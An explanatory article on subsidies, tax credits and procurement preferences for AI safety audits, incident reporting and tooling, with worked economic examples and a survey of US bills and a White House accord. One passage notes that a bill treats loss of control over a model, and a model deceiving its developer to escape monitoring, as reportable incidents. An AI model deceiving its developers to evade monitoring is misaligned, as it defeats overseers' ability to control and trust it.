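# Financial incentives for adopting AI safety practices: subsidies, tax credits and procurement preferences

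## What would a payment for AI safety practices pay for?

Financial incentives for AI safety practices are payments, tax reductions and commercial advantages that reward organisations for checking their AI systems, reporting failures or installing protective software. Governments usually provide them, though insurers and large customers can too. The economic justification is that an organisation pays the whole cost of making its AI system safer, while some of the benefit goes to its customers, its competitors and the public. Governments have long paid for comparable practices in health care, cybersecurity, workplace safety and environmental compliance, and most of the measured results come from those fields. Schemes for AI are few and new, and some critics would prefer governments to require safety rather than pay for it.

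### The companies and the practices

Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model in which several competing firms buy access to the same large language model, a type of AI that generates text. In one example, a travel agency puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about bookings. The chatbot gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency's reputation suffers.

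A *provider* is the company that builds an AI model and sells access to it. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own products or operations. The agency is a deployer. It connects the model to its booking system, writes the chatbot's instructions and perhaps trains the model further on its own records. The EU's AI Act defines providers differently. Its definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, includes a firm that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. An agency that commissions a chatbot and brands it as its own could therefore be both, so a scheme open only to "deployers" has to specify which definition it uses.

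An *audit* is a check of an AI system, or of the organisation running it, against stated criteria, by someone independent of those who built it. An outside firm auditing the agency might ask its chatbot several hundred questions about refunds and cancellations, compare the answers with the agency's actual terms, and look at how staff handle complaints. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include a company's internal reviews. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, points out that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest.

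*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of complete AI systems like the agency's, sets two conditions for an audit besides independence. The auditor must work systematically to a standard or certification, and must examine the risks of the whole system. Fewer than 5% of the studies in the review refer to an established standard, and about two thirds of the audits are concepts or proposals. A government that includes audits in a grant scheme for deployers therefore has little agreed practice to draw on and must write most of the criteria itself.

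An *incident report* is a record of harm or near-harm caused by an AI system, sent to a body outside the team responsible. If the chatbot invents a refund rule and a customer loses money, the agency could report it to a regulator or a public database. If an employee spots the false answer before anyone books, that is a near-harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in use and finds that they differ on whether to include near-harms. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes them. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" covers only grave harm that has occurred, such as a death or serious damage to property. The invented refund rule would fit the database's definition and almost certainly not the EU's, so a payment per report would buy very different things depending on the definition used.

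*Safety tooling* is software that tests, monitors or restricts an AI system in use. The agency might install a filter that blocks answers on legal questions, and a monitor that flags every conversation in which the chatbot promises a refund. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they require extra computing and some attacks get past them. Automated monitors also miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

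### Why the agency buys too little safety

An agency with a faulty chatbot does bear some of the cost. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death, that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. The airline's actual policy ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, but British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected that argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay for answers that chatbots make up.

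Air Canada had to pay only C$812.02, however, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. It would have to lose about fifty such cases before the awards reached C$40,000. It paid only because Moffatt exchanged emails with the company for months and then brought a claim, and it keeps the full fare when a misled customer gives up.

Most of the gain from a more accurate chatbot therefore goes to people other than the firm that pays for it. Economists call such a gain a positive *externality*. Customers gain most clearly. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the costs that users bear when AI output is false, from correcting decisions they have already made to spending time and money checking answers before relying on them. Other agencies also gain, because a fault that an auditor finds in one chatbot may be present in every chatbot that runs on the same model. *When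 Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar point about safety research, which consists mostly of knowledge and so spreads to competitors more readily than machinery does. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, applies the argument to providers, writing that safety research is "not necessarily of direct financial benefit to developers themselves".

The agency cannot charge any of these beneficiaries. It can hardly charge its own customers more either, since nobody can tell from a chat window whether the software behind it has passed an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem among the companies that build the most capable models, where a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost.

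Tsoy's model gives some reason to doubt the case for paying deployers. In it, competition pushes agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, because each tries to gain an edge over the others. If there are enough agencies and their trips are similar enough, they also spend more than would maximise market welfare, which Tsoy measures as consumers' gains from their purchases plus firms' profits. That measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, and the model sets catastrophic risks aside. The case for paying a deployer therefore depends on how much harm falls on people it never has to compensate, and is weak where a firm already pays for nearly all the damage its chatbot does.

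The law does not close the gap in the agency's case. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), since 2 August 2026 firms in the EU have had to tell users when they are dealing with an AI system. Much heavier duties for "high-risk" systems start in December 2027 in areas such as recruitment, credit and education, but these areas do not include customer service in travel.

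### One audit, worked through

Suppose an audit of the chatbot costs $40,000. It is worth $25,000 to the agency, through fewer complaints and a certificate to show business customers, and $60,000 to everyone else. These figures are invented, but their scale is plausible for a small firm. *SCITUS* (2026), a Canadian adaptation of a US framework for managing AI risk, estimates that the technology for AI governance costs an organisation with one to five AI systems $30,000 to $80,000 in the first year, excluding staff costs.

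The agency declines the audit because it would pay $40,000 and receive $25,000 of the benefit. The total benefit would have been $85,000, so a net gain of $45,000 is lost.

In general, write *C* for the cost, *B* for the benefit to the firm, *E* for the benefit to others and *S* for the payment. The firm buys the audit if

*B* + *S* > *C*,

while the audit is worthwhile for everyone taken together if

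*B* + *E* > *C*.

A payment is useful when the second condition holds but the firm would not buy without help, which means *B* < *C* < *B* + *E*. Here *C* − *B* is $15,000, so any payment above that changes the decision. With a payment of $16,000, the agency gains $1,000, taxpayers lose $16,000 and other people gain $60,000. The total gain is still $45,000, because it comes from the audit, and the payment only transfers money from taxpayers to the agency.

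Paying more buys nothing extra, since a government that covered the whole $40,000 would get the same single audit and leave the agency $25,000 better off. But the government cannot see *B*, and the agency, which has a rough idea of it, has a reason to understate it. *E* is even harder to know because it consists largely of wrong bookings that never happened.

### Five ways to pay

Advocates have proposed several ways to provide the money. The Berlin think tank interface has urged the EU and its member states to build a market for outside assessment with competitions, grants and funding. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes using the US tax system. However, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which runs public prediction questions, found that no tax incentive for AI security audits had got past the proposal stage in the US or the UK. Brundage and colleagues recommend including audits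 in public procurement and clarifying what insurance covers. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* groups such rewards as an alternative to mandates and penalties.

| Instrument | Who pays | When the money arrives | What proof the payer asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant or voucher | A government body or a foundation | Before the work, in instalments, or when the auditor redeems the voucher | An application and a quote, then the invoice and usually the audit report |
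| Tax credit | The treasury, by giving up tax revenue | After the firm files its tax return, often a year or more after it spent the money | Records showing that the spending qualifies, in case the tax authority checks |
| Procurement preference | The public buyer, through a higher price or a narrower choice of suppliers | Only if the firm wins the contract, and then as it delivers | A certificate or audit report with the bid |
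| Insurance discount | The insurer, out of the claims it expects to avoid | At the start or renewal of the policy, as a lower premium | A questionnaire, an audit report or evidence that a tool is running |
| General subsidy with a safety condition | The body that runs the subsidy, for example one that helps small firms adopt AI | Together with the subsidy | A declaration or certificate on application, sometimes a later inspection |

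For the agency, timing and certainty matter as much as the amount. A $16,000 voucher immediately cuts the bill to $24,000. With a tax credit of the same size, the agency has to find the full $40,000 first and wait for the credit. In a year without profits, the credit is worth nothing unless the treasury pays it out in cash or lets the agency carry it over. The value of a procurement preference is uncertain. If a public contract would bring $100,000 in profit, the preference has to raise the agency's chance of winning by more than 15 percentage points to match the payment, and an agency that sells only to holidaymakers gets nothing from it. Insurance discounts tend to be too small on their own for a firm of this size. A 20% discount on a $10,000 annual premium takes seven and a half years to add up to $15,000.

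The general subsidy works differently. Suppose a government offers the agency $50,000 towards installing a chatbot, on condition that the chatbot is audited. The agency would then buy an audit that costs it $15,000 rather than lose the $50,000. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* compares arrangements of this type in a theoretical model of AI developers. In the model, subsidies that developers can spend only on safety research do better than unrestricted help with computing costs. Subsidies that depend on certified safety can do considerably better again, both in safety gained and in cost. Certification needs a third party who can check the developers' plans, and such checks are hard to provide for deployers because there are few agreed audit standards.

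### How to tell whether a payment worked

Suppose 100 travel agencies qualify for the $16,000 payment and 20 claim it. *Take-up*, the share of eligible firms that claim a payment, is then 20%. Low take-up can mean that the payment is too small, the paperwork is too heavy, or most agencies have never heard of it.

Suppose 8 of the 20 claimants value the audit at $45,000 and would have bought it without the payment. The other 12 audits are the programme's *additionality*, the adoption that would not have happened without the payment. The $128,000 paid to the 8 is *deadweight*, money that went to firms that would have adopted the practice anyway. The programme spent $320,000 in all, which is $16,000 per claimant but about $26,700 per additional audit. That is still well below the $60,000 benefit to others. If 16 of the 20 would have bought the audit unaided, each additional audit would have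 cost the public $80,000, more than others gained from it.

*Persistence* is the share of adopters that keep the practice after the payments end. An agency that values an audit at $25,000 will drop it once it has to pay the full $40,000 again, unless audits have become cheaper or the agency has learned that they are worth more. Repeat audits could plausibly be cheaper, since *SCITUS* puts technology costs for small organisations at $30,000 to $80,000 in the first year and $20,000 to $50,000 a year after that. Persistence can also overstate the payments' lasting effect. If 9 of the 20 agencies still buy audits two years later, persistence is 45%, but 8 of those 9 may be the agencies that would have bought audits without the payments.

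The remaining risk is *symbolic adoption*, which means meeting the formal condition for a payment without changing how the system is run. The $60,000 benefit to other people in the worked example depends on the agency correcting what the auditor finds. Suppose the auditor finds that the chatbot invents cancellation terms, and fixing it would cost another $10,000. An agency that wanted the audit mainly for its certificate can claim the payment, file the report and leave the chatbot as it was. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that audits of providers could turn into a "checkbox exercise". If 4 of the 12 additional agencies behave like this, only 8 real improvements remain, at $40,000 of public money each. A payer who asks only for an invoice and a certificate cannot tell which agencies made the improvements.

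## Why pay companies instead of requiring safety?

A government that required audits would pay nobody, so it would not waste money on audits that companies would have bought anyway. Every travel agency with a chatbot would have to buy an audit, even if it valued the audit at less than the price. The case for paying companies therefore depends on the obstacles to a requirement and on what payments can achieve that a requirement cannot.

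In an April 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, argued for "catalytic regulation", his term for rewards that steer market forces towards safety. He proposes tax credits for companies' safety research and for customers who buy certified AI services, advantages in government purchasing, and honours such as a presidential medal. Most of his argument concerns American providers that train *frontier models*, the most capable models of their time. He argues that mandates lack political support in the US, while rewards impose no compliance costs and so avoid the opposition that mandates meet. He adds that rewards produce knowledge that later mandates will need and strengthen the people inside companies who already care about safety. Since rewards are cheap and rule out no other policy, he sees little downside.

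### Are mandates politically out of reach?

Arbel's political evidence was the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which treated AI mainly as a race with China, and an industry lobby that resisted even mild proposals. Some later events support him. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause ruling out mandatory licensing under that framework. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

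Illinois and California moved the other way, toward requirements. On 6 July Illinois adopted the first US requirement for third-party audits of large frontier developers (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). The bill passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to NBC News, as cited by the website anintent (2026). Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules, dates the first annual audit to 2028. California has passed laws creating a register of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification bodies. In November its governor proposed requiring independent testing throughout a model's training and use (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

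Voters then elected a Congress in which Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January 2027, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Several federal bills now contain the kind of mandate that Arbel thought unrealistic. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) cover two others, each with sponsors from both parties.

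| Proposal | What developers would have to do | How the government could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Undergo independent audits and report safety incidents; no binding federal safety standards | Block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Meet government safety standards and admit government evaluators | Block release, impose civil penalties; developers also liable for unintended actions against third parties |
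| American AI Security Act | Give the National Security Agency access to a model before release, for a review of 30 days or sometimes 60 | Make release depend, in most cases, on following the agency's recommendations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut a system down, and report incidents within 15 days | Order a shutdown; fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |

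The AI industry does not uniformly oppose safety requirements. OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation on 30 November that would require risk assessments and let the government block unsafe models. Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, defends it as clear rules plus "an outside set of eyes" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs.

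None of these bills is law, though, and passing one would still be difficult. Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Trump has objected to anything that could hinder the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take 18 months to come into force, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, those provisions would start in July 2028. Arbel was wrong about the appetite for mandates, at least by the end of the year, but he may still be right that rewards could arrive sooner.

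### The White House accord

Trump chose a third option, promises with no payment or penalty attached. On 29 September 2026 he and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (which later White House statements list as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Each company committed to having internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive their reports. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

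The companies did not set dates until 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to hire an external auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are to be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee review by then.

No payment came with these commitments. No grant, tax credit or purchasing advantage appears in the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), or in the December statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But President Trump did tell reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The prospect of lighter regulation may have been worth more to the companies than any audit subsidy, though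 that is hard to measure from outside.

The accord leaves most of the audit undefined. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so the company's own intentions are the criterion. Companies must also hire the auditor a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditor to check. The reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four commitments requires anyone to publish them.

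The accord also doesn't settle what happens after a bad result, beyond a general promise to fix problems. Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, argues that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). If the six signatories keep their word, nearly all of a subsidy for hiring an auditor would now pay for something they would do anyway. The accord does nothing for smaller developers or for deployers such as the travel agency.

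### Compliance costs, knowledge and culture

Arbel writes that tax credits and procurement incentives "neither impose compliance costs nor slow development". That is true for companies that ignore the incentives, but claiming one requires a company to prove it did the work, and Arbel concedes that safety research is hard to tell apart from ordinary development. The research credit he proposes with the tax scholar Mirit Eyal therefore includes attestation and audits.

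Arbel's credit for customers also imposes costs on companies that don't get certified. If buyers of certified services get 10% back, an uncertified provider must charge $90 to compete with a certified one that charges $100. He wants this pressure because it would reach foreign developers whom US law cannot easily regulate. But a provider that expects to lose customers because of the credit has much the same reason to lobby against it as against a mandate.

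His claim about knowledge has better support. Scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a better score may show only that the model is more capable. CDT also found in September 2026 that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that experts agree little on the main risks. If a law required a particular test now, it could easily be the wrong one.

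Lawmakers can, however, require a lot without choosing a test. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the same few measures recur in US state and international rules, including written safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessments. Mandates can also produce knowledge. Fathom, which advocates independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers who can improve their methods and lose their licence if their work fails.

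Mandates also apply to companies that would rather hide their problems. The July text of the bill *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a reportable incident, along with some cases of a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. Few companies would volunteer such a report for a modest payment. Rewards have a clearer advantage in research, because a government can make a company run an existing test but not invent a better one.

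Arbel's examples about culture come from other industries and involve no payments. Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars, and let competitors use the design. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear industry set up its own body to promote professional safety norms. A federal regulator was already licensing every US reactor by then, so the industry had reasons beyond professional pride to act. The two cases show that companies sometimes act before a specific rule requires it, but not that money changes their culture.

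Arbel's other evidence concerns honours. He cites a government-commissioned estimate that the Baldrige quality award, which carries no cash prize, returned about $820 in benefits for each dollar of cost. He also notes that worksites in a recognition programme run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) have injury rates about 50% below industry averages. But OSHA generally admits only sites whose rates are already below average, which explains part of that gap. Arbel expects the effects of status to last longer than those of tax credits.

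### Who should bear the cost of the risk?

The main argument of principle against paying comes from environmental law. Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever causes a risk should pay to prevent it. A provider earns the revenue from its model, so a subsidy for making that model safer shifts part of its production costs to taxpayers, including people the model may harm. The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act follows the opposite logic. Congress is considering both approaches for data centres. One House bill would make them pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure, while a Senate bill would keep their tax benefits but attach efficiency conditions, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

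The principle is a stronger objection to some payments than to others. An audit of the travel agency's chatbot deals with a risk the agency created. Published research on detecting deception in models helps every developer, and a government that funds it is buying a public good, much as it does when it funds a university laboratory.

William Baumol and Wallace Oates showed in *The Theory of Environmental Policy* (second edition, 1988) that a subsidy for cutting pollution can give each firm the same incentive as a tax and still leave more pollution overall, because the subsidy raises profits and attracts firms into the polluting industry, while the tax drives some out.

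Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 travel agencies run chatbots and each unaudited chatbot does $100,000 of harm to other people. An audit, with the same cost and benefits as before, cuts that to $40,000. Every agency would buy an audit if it were paid $16,000 to do so or charged $16,000 for running an unaudited chatbot, since either amount exceeds the audit's net cost of $15,000. Total harm falls from $10 million to $4 million either way.

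The payment and the charge affect the number of chatbots differently. The payment leaves each agency $1,000 better off, while the charge leaves each $15,000 worse off. If 10 agencies drop their chatbots because of the charge, harm falls further, to $3.6 million. If the government overpays by covering the audit's full price of $40,000, each agency gains $25,000, and perhaps 20 more agencies set up chatbots, bringing harm to $4.8 million.

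The payment would do worse than no policy only if the number of chatbots passed 250. In general, with *n*₀ firms before the subsidy and *n*₁ after it, and harm per firm of *H* before and *h* after, total harm rises if

*n*₁ / *n*₀ > *H* / *h*.

The objection therefore matters most when the subsidised practice reduces harm only slightly. If an audit cut harm only from $100,000 to $90,000, 12 newcomers would be enough to raise total harm above its original level. Entry is less of a concern among frontier developers, since nobody would spend more than $100 million training a model (the threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act) to claim an audit subsidy. But if safety work cannot be separated from capability work, a research credit would make it cheaper for existing developers to build more powerful models.

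### Do rich laboratories need the money?

Frontier developers can afford their own auditors. Amodei says that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and it did so without a subsidy.

Arbel replies that the money is meant to change how companies divide their budgets. He compares it to the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave pharmaceutical companies a tax credit for work on treatments for rare diseases. The companies had plenty of capital but little reason to spend it on drugs with few buyers. Hundreds of orphan drugs won approval in the following decades. His AI example is OpenAI, which promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time and, by his account, gave the team 1% to 2%.

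Suppose a research director has $10 million of computing time to assign, and expects a return of $12 million from a capability project and $10 million from a safety project. The director will choose the capability project, however wealthy the company is. A $2.5 million credit for the safety project would reverse that decision, but it would change nothing if the capability project returned $30 million. Arbel's reply therefore works only where the two returns are fairly close, and the OpenAI figures suggest that they may not be.

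The comparison with orphan drugs is also imperfect. The Act gave companies seven years of exclusive sales as well as the tax credit, so not all the approvals can be attributed to the credit, and some of the drugs would have been developed anyway. Officials can decide whether a drug qualifies by counting the patients with the disease, but they have no similar count to separate safety research from other AI research. An orphan drug earns revenue for its maker, whereas competitors can copy a published safety method. Pharmaceutical companies also did not cause the rare diseases, so the polluter-pays objection never applied to them.

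Arbel thinks companies would have no reason to divert modest safety subsidies into capability research, since they already spend heavily on it. But a company could still describe work it had already planned as safety research, and the tax credit would then pay for something it would have done anyway.

### Would payments delay rules?

A subsidy could forestall stronger regulation by letting legislators say they had acted and by giving recipients a programme to defend, although Arbel writes that rewards "foreclose nothing". Hashim (2026) raised a similar concern about weak legislation in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, after a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked in October 2026. Hashim argued that passing the bill could forestall stronger regulation at a moment when lawmakers were unusually open to it.

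No AI case directly tests whether payments reduce the pressure for regulation, because the US tax incentives for AI audits are still only proposals. The closest test is the accord, another mild measure that might have reduced that pressure. The SAFE AI Act outline and the MONITOR Act both appeared after it, although an election in between also pushed Congress towards regulation. Advocates of payments may also still support rules. ARI proposed a tax incentive in 2025, and in September 2026 it joined other groups in telling Senate leaders that audits must be mandatory and independent (ARI, 2026).

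Legislators could reduce the risk of delay by giving a payment an end date. For example, smaller developers that submitted to evaluation in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect could receive a payment that stopped on the day evaluation became mandatory. These early evaluations would also give evaluators some practice.

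## Should the money go to the provider or to the deployer?

When a travel agency builds a chatbot on another company's model, the model's provider trains it to avoid insults and unqualified advice, and the agency can add its own safety training. A government that wants a safer chatbot could pay for either company's training. No government has tried both and compared the results, so the arguments for each rely on economic models and one laboratory experiment.

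### How the two parties share the work

Tsoy's 2026 model has one provider and *m* competing deployers, who act in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. Each deployer negotiates an access fee with the provider.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell.

Everyone looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the model backwards from the last step.

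The provider's data helps every deployer, but it fits a travel agency less well than the agency's own records do. Tsoy therefore models a deployer's total safety level as *k* + *n*^ρ, where *k* is the deployer's own data, *n* is the provider's data, and ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well general data transfers to a particular business.

More safety means fewer accidents, and so lower costs. The deployer chooses *k* to minimise the sum of its accident losses and its spending on data:

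*Ab* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β + λ*k*.

Here *b* is the accident cost when the model has had no extra safety training, and β measures how quickly that cost falls as data accumulates. *A* measures how strongly the deployer's profit responds to its costs, and is larger in bigger markets and smaller when there are more competitors. λ is the price of one unit of the deployer's data.

The deployer keeps adding data until the next unit saves only as much as it costs. That happens when total safety reaches

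*k*_m = (β*bA* / λ)^(1/(1+β)),

so *k*_m works as a target, and the deployer supplies whatever part of it the provider has not:

*k*\* = max(0, *k*_m − *n*^ρ).

The provider pays nothing for accidents in the main version of the model, and invests only because safer models command higher fees. Each extra unit of total safety it supplies saves every deployer λ, and in the negotiations it wins a share φ of that saving. Suppose deployers pay a flat subscription and still add some data themselves. If λ_p is the provider's own price per unit of data, its contribution is then

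*n*^ρ = (*m*φρλ / λ_p)^(ρ/(1−ρ)).

This formula contains λ, the deployers' price, so a subsidy that makes data cheaper for deployers also makes the provider's work less valuable to them, and the provider does less of it.

### A subsidy for deployers, worked through

Suppose 100 travel agencies use the same model, with β = 1, ρ = 0.5 and φ = 0.6, and take these invented dollar figures. A batch of data costs an agency $1,000 and the provider $500. An agency's accident losses are $10 million divided by its total number of batches, or $100,000 at 100 batches. One more batch would then save about $1,000, which is what it costs, so *k*_m is 100. The provider's formula gives a contribution of 60, which requires it to collect 3,600 batches of general data. Each agency adds the other 40.

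Now the government pays 36% of the agencies' data costs. A batch costs them $640, and their target rises to 125 batches. The provider's contribution falls by 36%, from 60 to 38.4, so each agency collects 86.6 batches rather than 40. Of the 46.6 extra batches, only 25 make the chatbot safer. The other 21.6 replace work the provider has stopped doing.

This is an example of *crowding out*, in which a payment weakens another reason to act or displaces someone else's spending. It is also wasteful, because 100 agencies now each do separately what the provider did once for all of them. The provider saves about $1.1 million by cutting back, while the agencies spend $2.2 million, partly at public expense, to replace what it did. Of the $3.1 million the government pays the agencies, about $1.3 million ends up as extra profit for the provider, mostly through its lower costs.

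The timing of the displacement could also mislead an evaluator. If the subsidy arrives after the provider has trained its model, the provider has already contributed 60, and each agency collects 65 batches to reach 125. When the provider trains its next model, it contributes only 38.4, so the same level of safety costs the government a third more.

The table compares this subsidy with some alternatives, all calculated from Tsoy's formulas.

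| Policy | Provider's contribution | Each agency's batches | Total safety | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 100 | $0 |
| 36% off agencies' data | 38.4 | 86.6 | 125 | $3.1 million |
| 36% off the provider's data | 93.8 | 6.3 | 100 | $1.6 million |
| 69% off the provider's data | 125 | 0 | 125 | $5.4 million |
| Legal minimum of 125 | 60 | 65 | 125 | $0, plus enforcement |
| $5,100 to each agency that reaches 125 | 60 | 65 | 125 | $0.5 million, plus checking |

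A moderate subsidy to the provider adds no safety here, because the agencies cut their own work by the same amount, but it saves the industry money. Without a policy, the provider and the agencies together spend $5.8 million to reach 100. The provider alone could reach 100 for $5 million, but it stops at 60 because it keeps only 60% of what its work saves the agencies. The agencies would pay it more if they negotiated as a group, but each negotiates separately. Tsoy suggests that a provider subsidy could solve this problem, with taxes on the same companies covering part of the cost.

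The last two rows of the table show how much the form of a payment matters. Going from 100 to 125 costs an agency $25,000 in data and saves it $20,000 in accidents, so a flat payment of a little over $5,000 would be enough to persuade it. The 36% subsidy pays each agency about $31,200, mostly for batches that it or the provider would have collected anyway. The flat payment also leaves the price of data unchanged, so the provider has no reason to cut back. But the government would have to measure each chatbot's total safety, which is much harder than checking invoices for data.

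### When the provider already does everything

Suppose instead that the provider's batches cost $200. Its contribution rises to about 114, which is more than the agencies' target of 100, so the agencies collect nothing. A subsidy to the agencies then has no effect until it raises their target above 114, which takes a discount of about 24%. If the government offered 20%, no agency would claim it, and an official might wrongly blame the paperwork.

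A 20% subsidy to the provider would raise everyone's safety from 114 to 123, at a cost of about $0.6 million. In Tsoy's analysis, therefore, money for deployers raises safety if they already invest in it themselves, and money for the provider raises safety if they don't. A bank that trains a model on its own complaints records probably belongs to the first group, while a small agency that connects its booking system to a commercial model and adds no safety training probably belongs to the second.

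Deployers that use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a third case. In Tsoy's appendix, these deployers do nearly all the additional safety work, because no provider is investing in the hope of higher fees. A subsidy to them therefore does not displace provider investment.

### Limits of the model

Tsoy assumes that all deployers are alike, which hides one way a subsidy could do harm. An appendix allows them to differ, and its formulas imply that a small agency can lose. In the first example, an agency with very little at stake might have a target of 40, which the provider's 60 covers completely. The 36% subsidy raises the agency's target to 50, but the provider's contribution falls to 38.4. The agency tops this up only to 50, so the subsidy lowers its chatbot's safety from 60 to 50.

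Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that measure safety correctly and fines large enough that nobody cheats. In practice, payers would have to accept weaker evidence. The model subsidises data and training, not audits, so an audit voucher would fit into it only if the agency then fixed the problems the audit found.

Safer chatbots are also cheaper to run, so deployers sell more. If some harm to customers remains no matter how much data anyone collects, the extra sales increase that harm. Tsoy shows that the best level of safety investment can therefore be lower when harm to consumers is counted.

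The model also suggests that who receives the subsidy matters more than who bears the liability. If a government moves part of the existing liability from deployers to the provider, the provider charges higher fees to cover it, and safety investment stays the same. Fee changes cannot fully offset a subsidy in this way, because a subsidy changes the price of one party's work relative to the other's.

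Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, studied subsidies for the computing that deployers need to train a provider's model further. They assumed one provider and two competing deployers, and measured product quality rather than safety. In this setting, the subsidies benefit consumers only when the costs of computing and data preparation are already low. This is another reason to check costs before choosing a recipient, though safety may not respond to subsidies as quality does.

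### Weak conditions can backfire

In the table, a minimum standard appears to do better than a subsidy, but that depends on how the provider earns its money. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one provider and one deployer who agree how to split the revenue before either invests. In this model, a weak minimum standard for the deployer alone can leave the product less safe than no standard would.

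In an example from Laufer and colleagues, safety without regulation is 0.5, and with the revenue split equally, each party contributes 0.25. Suppose a regulator then requires the deployer to reach 0.49, slightly less than the two already achieve. The provider knows the deployer must reach 0.49 regardless, so it contributes nothing. The deployer does all the work, safety falls to 0.49, and the deployer's payoff drops from about 0.19 to almost zero. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard has this effect whenever the two parties share the revenue and their costs rise with the square of the work they do.

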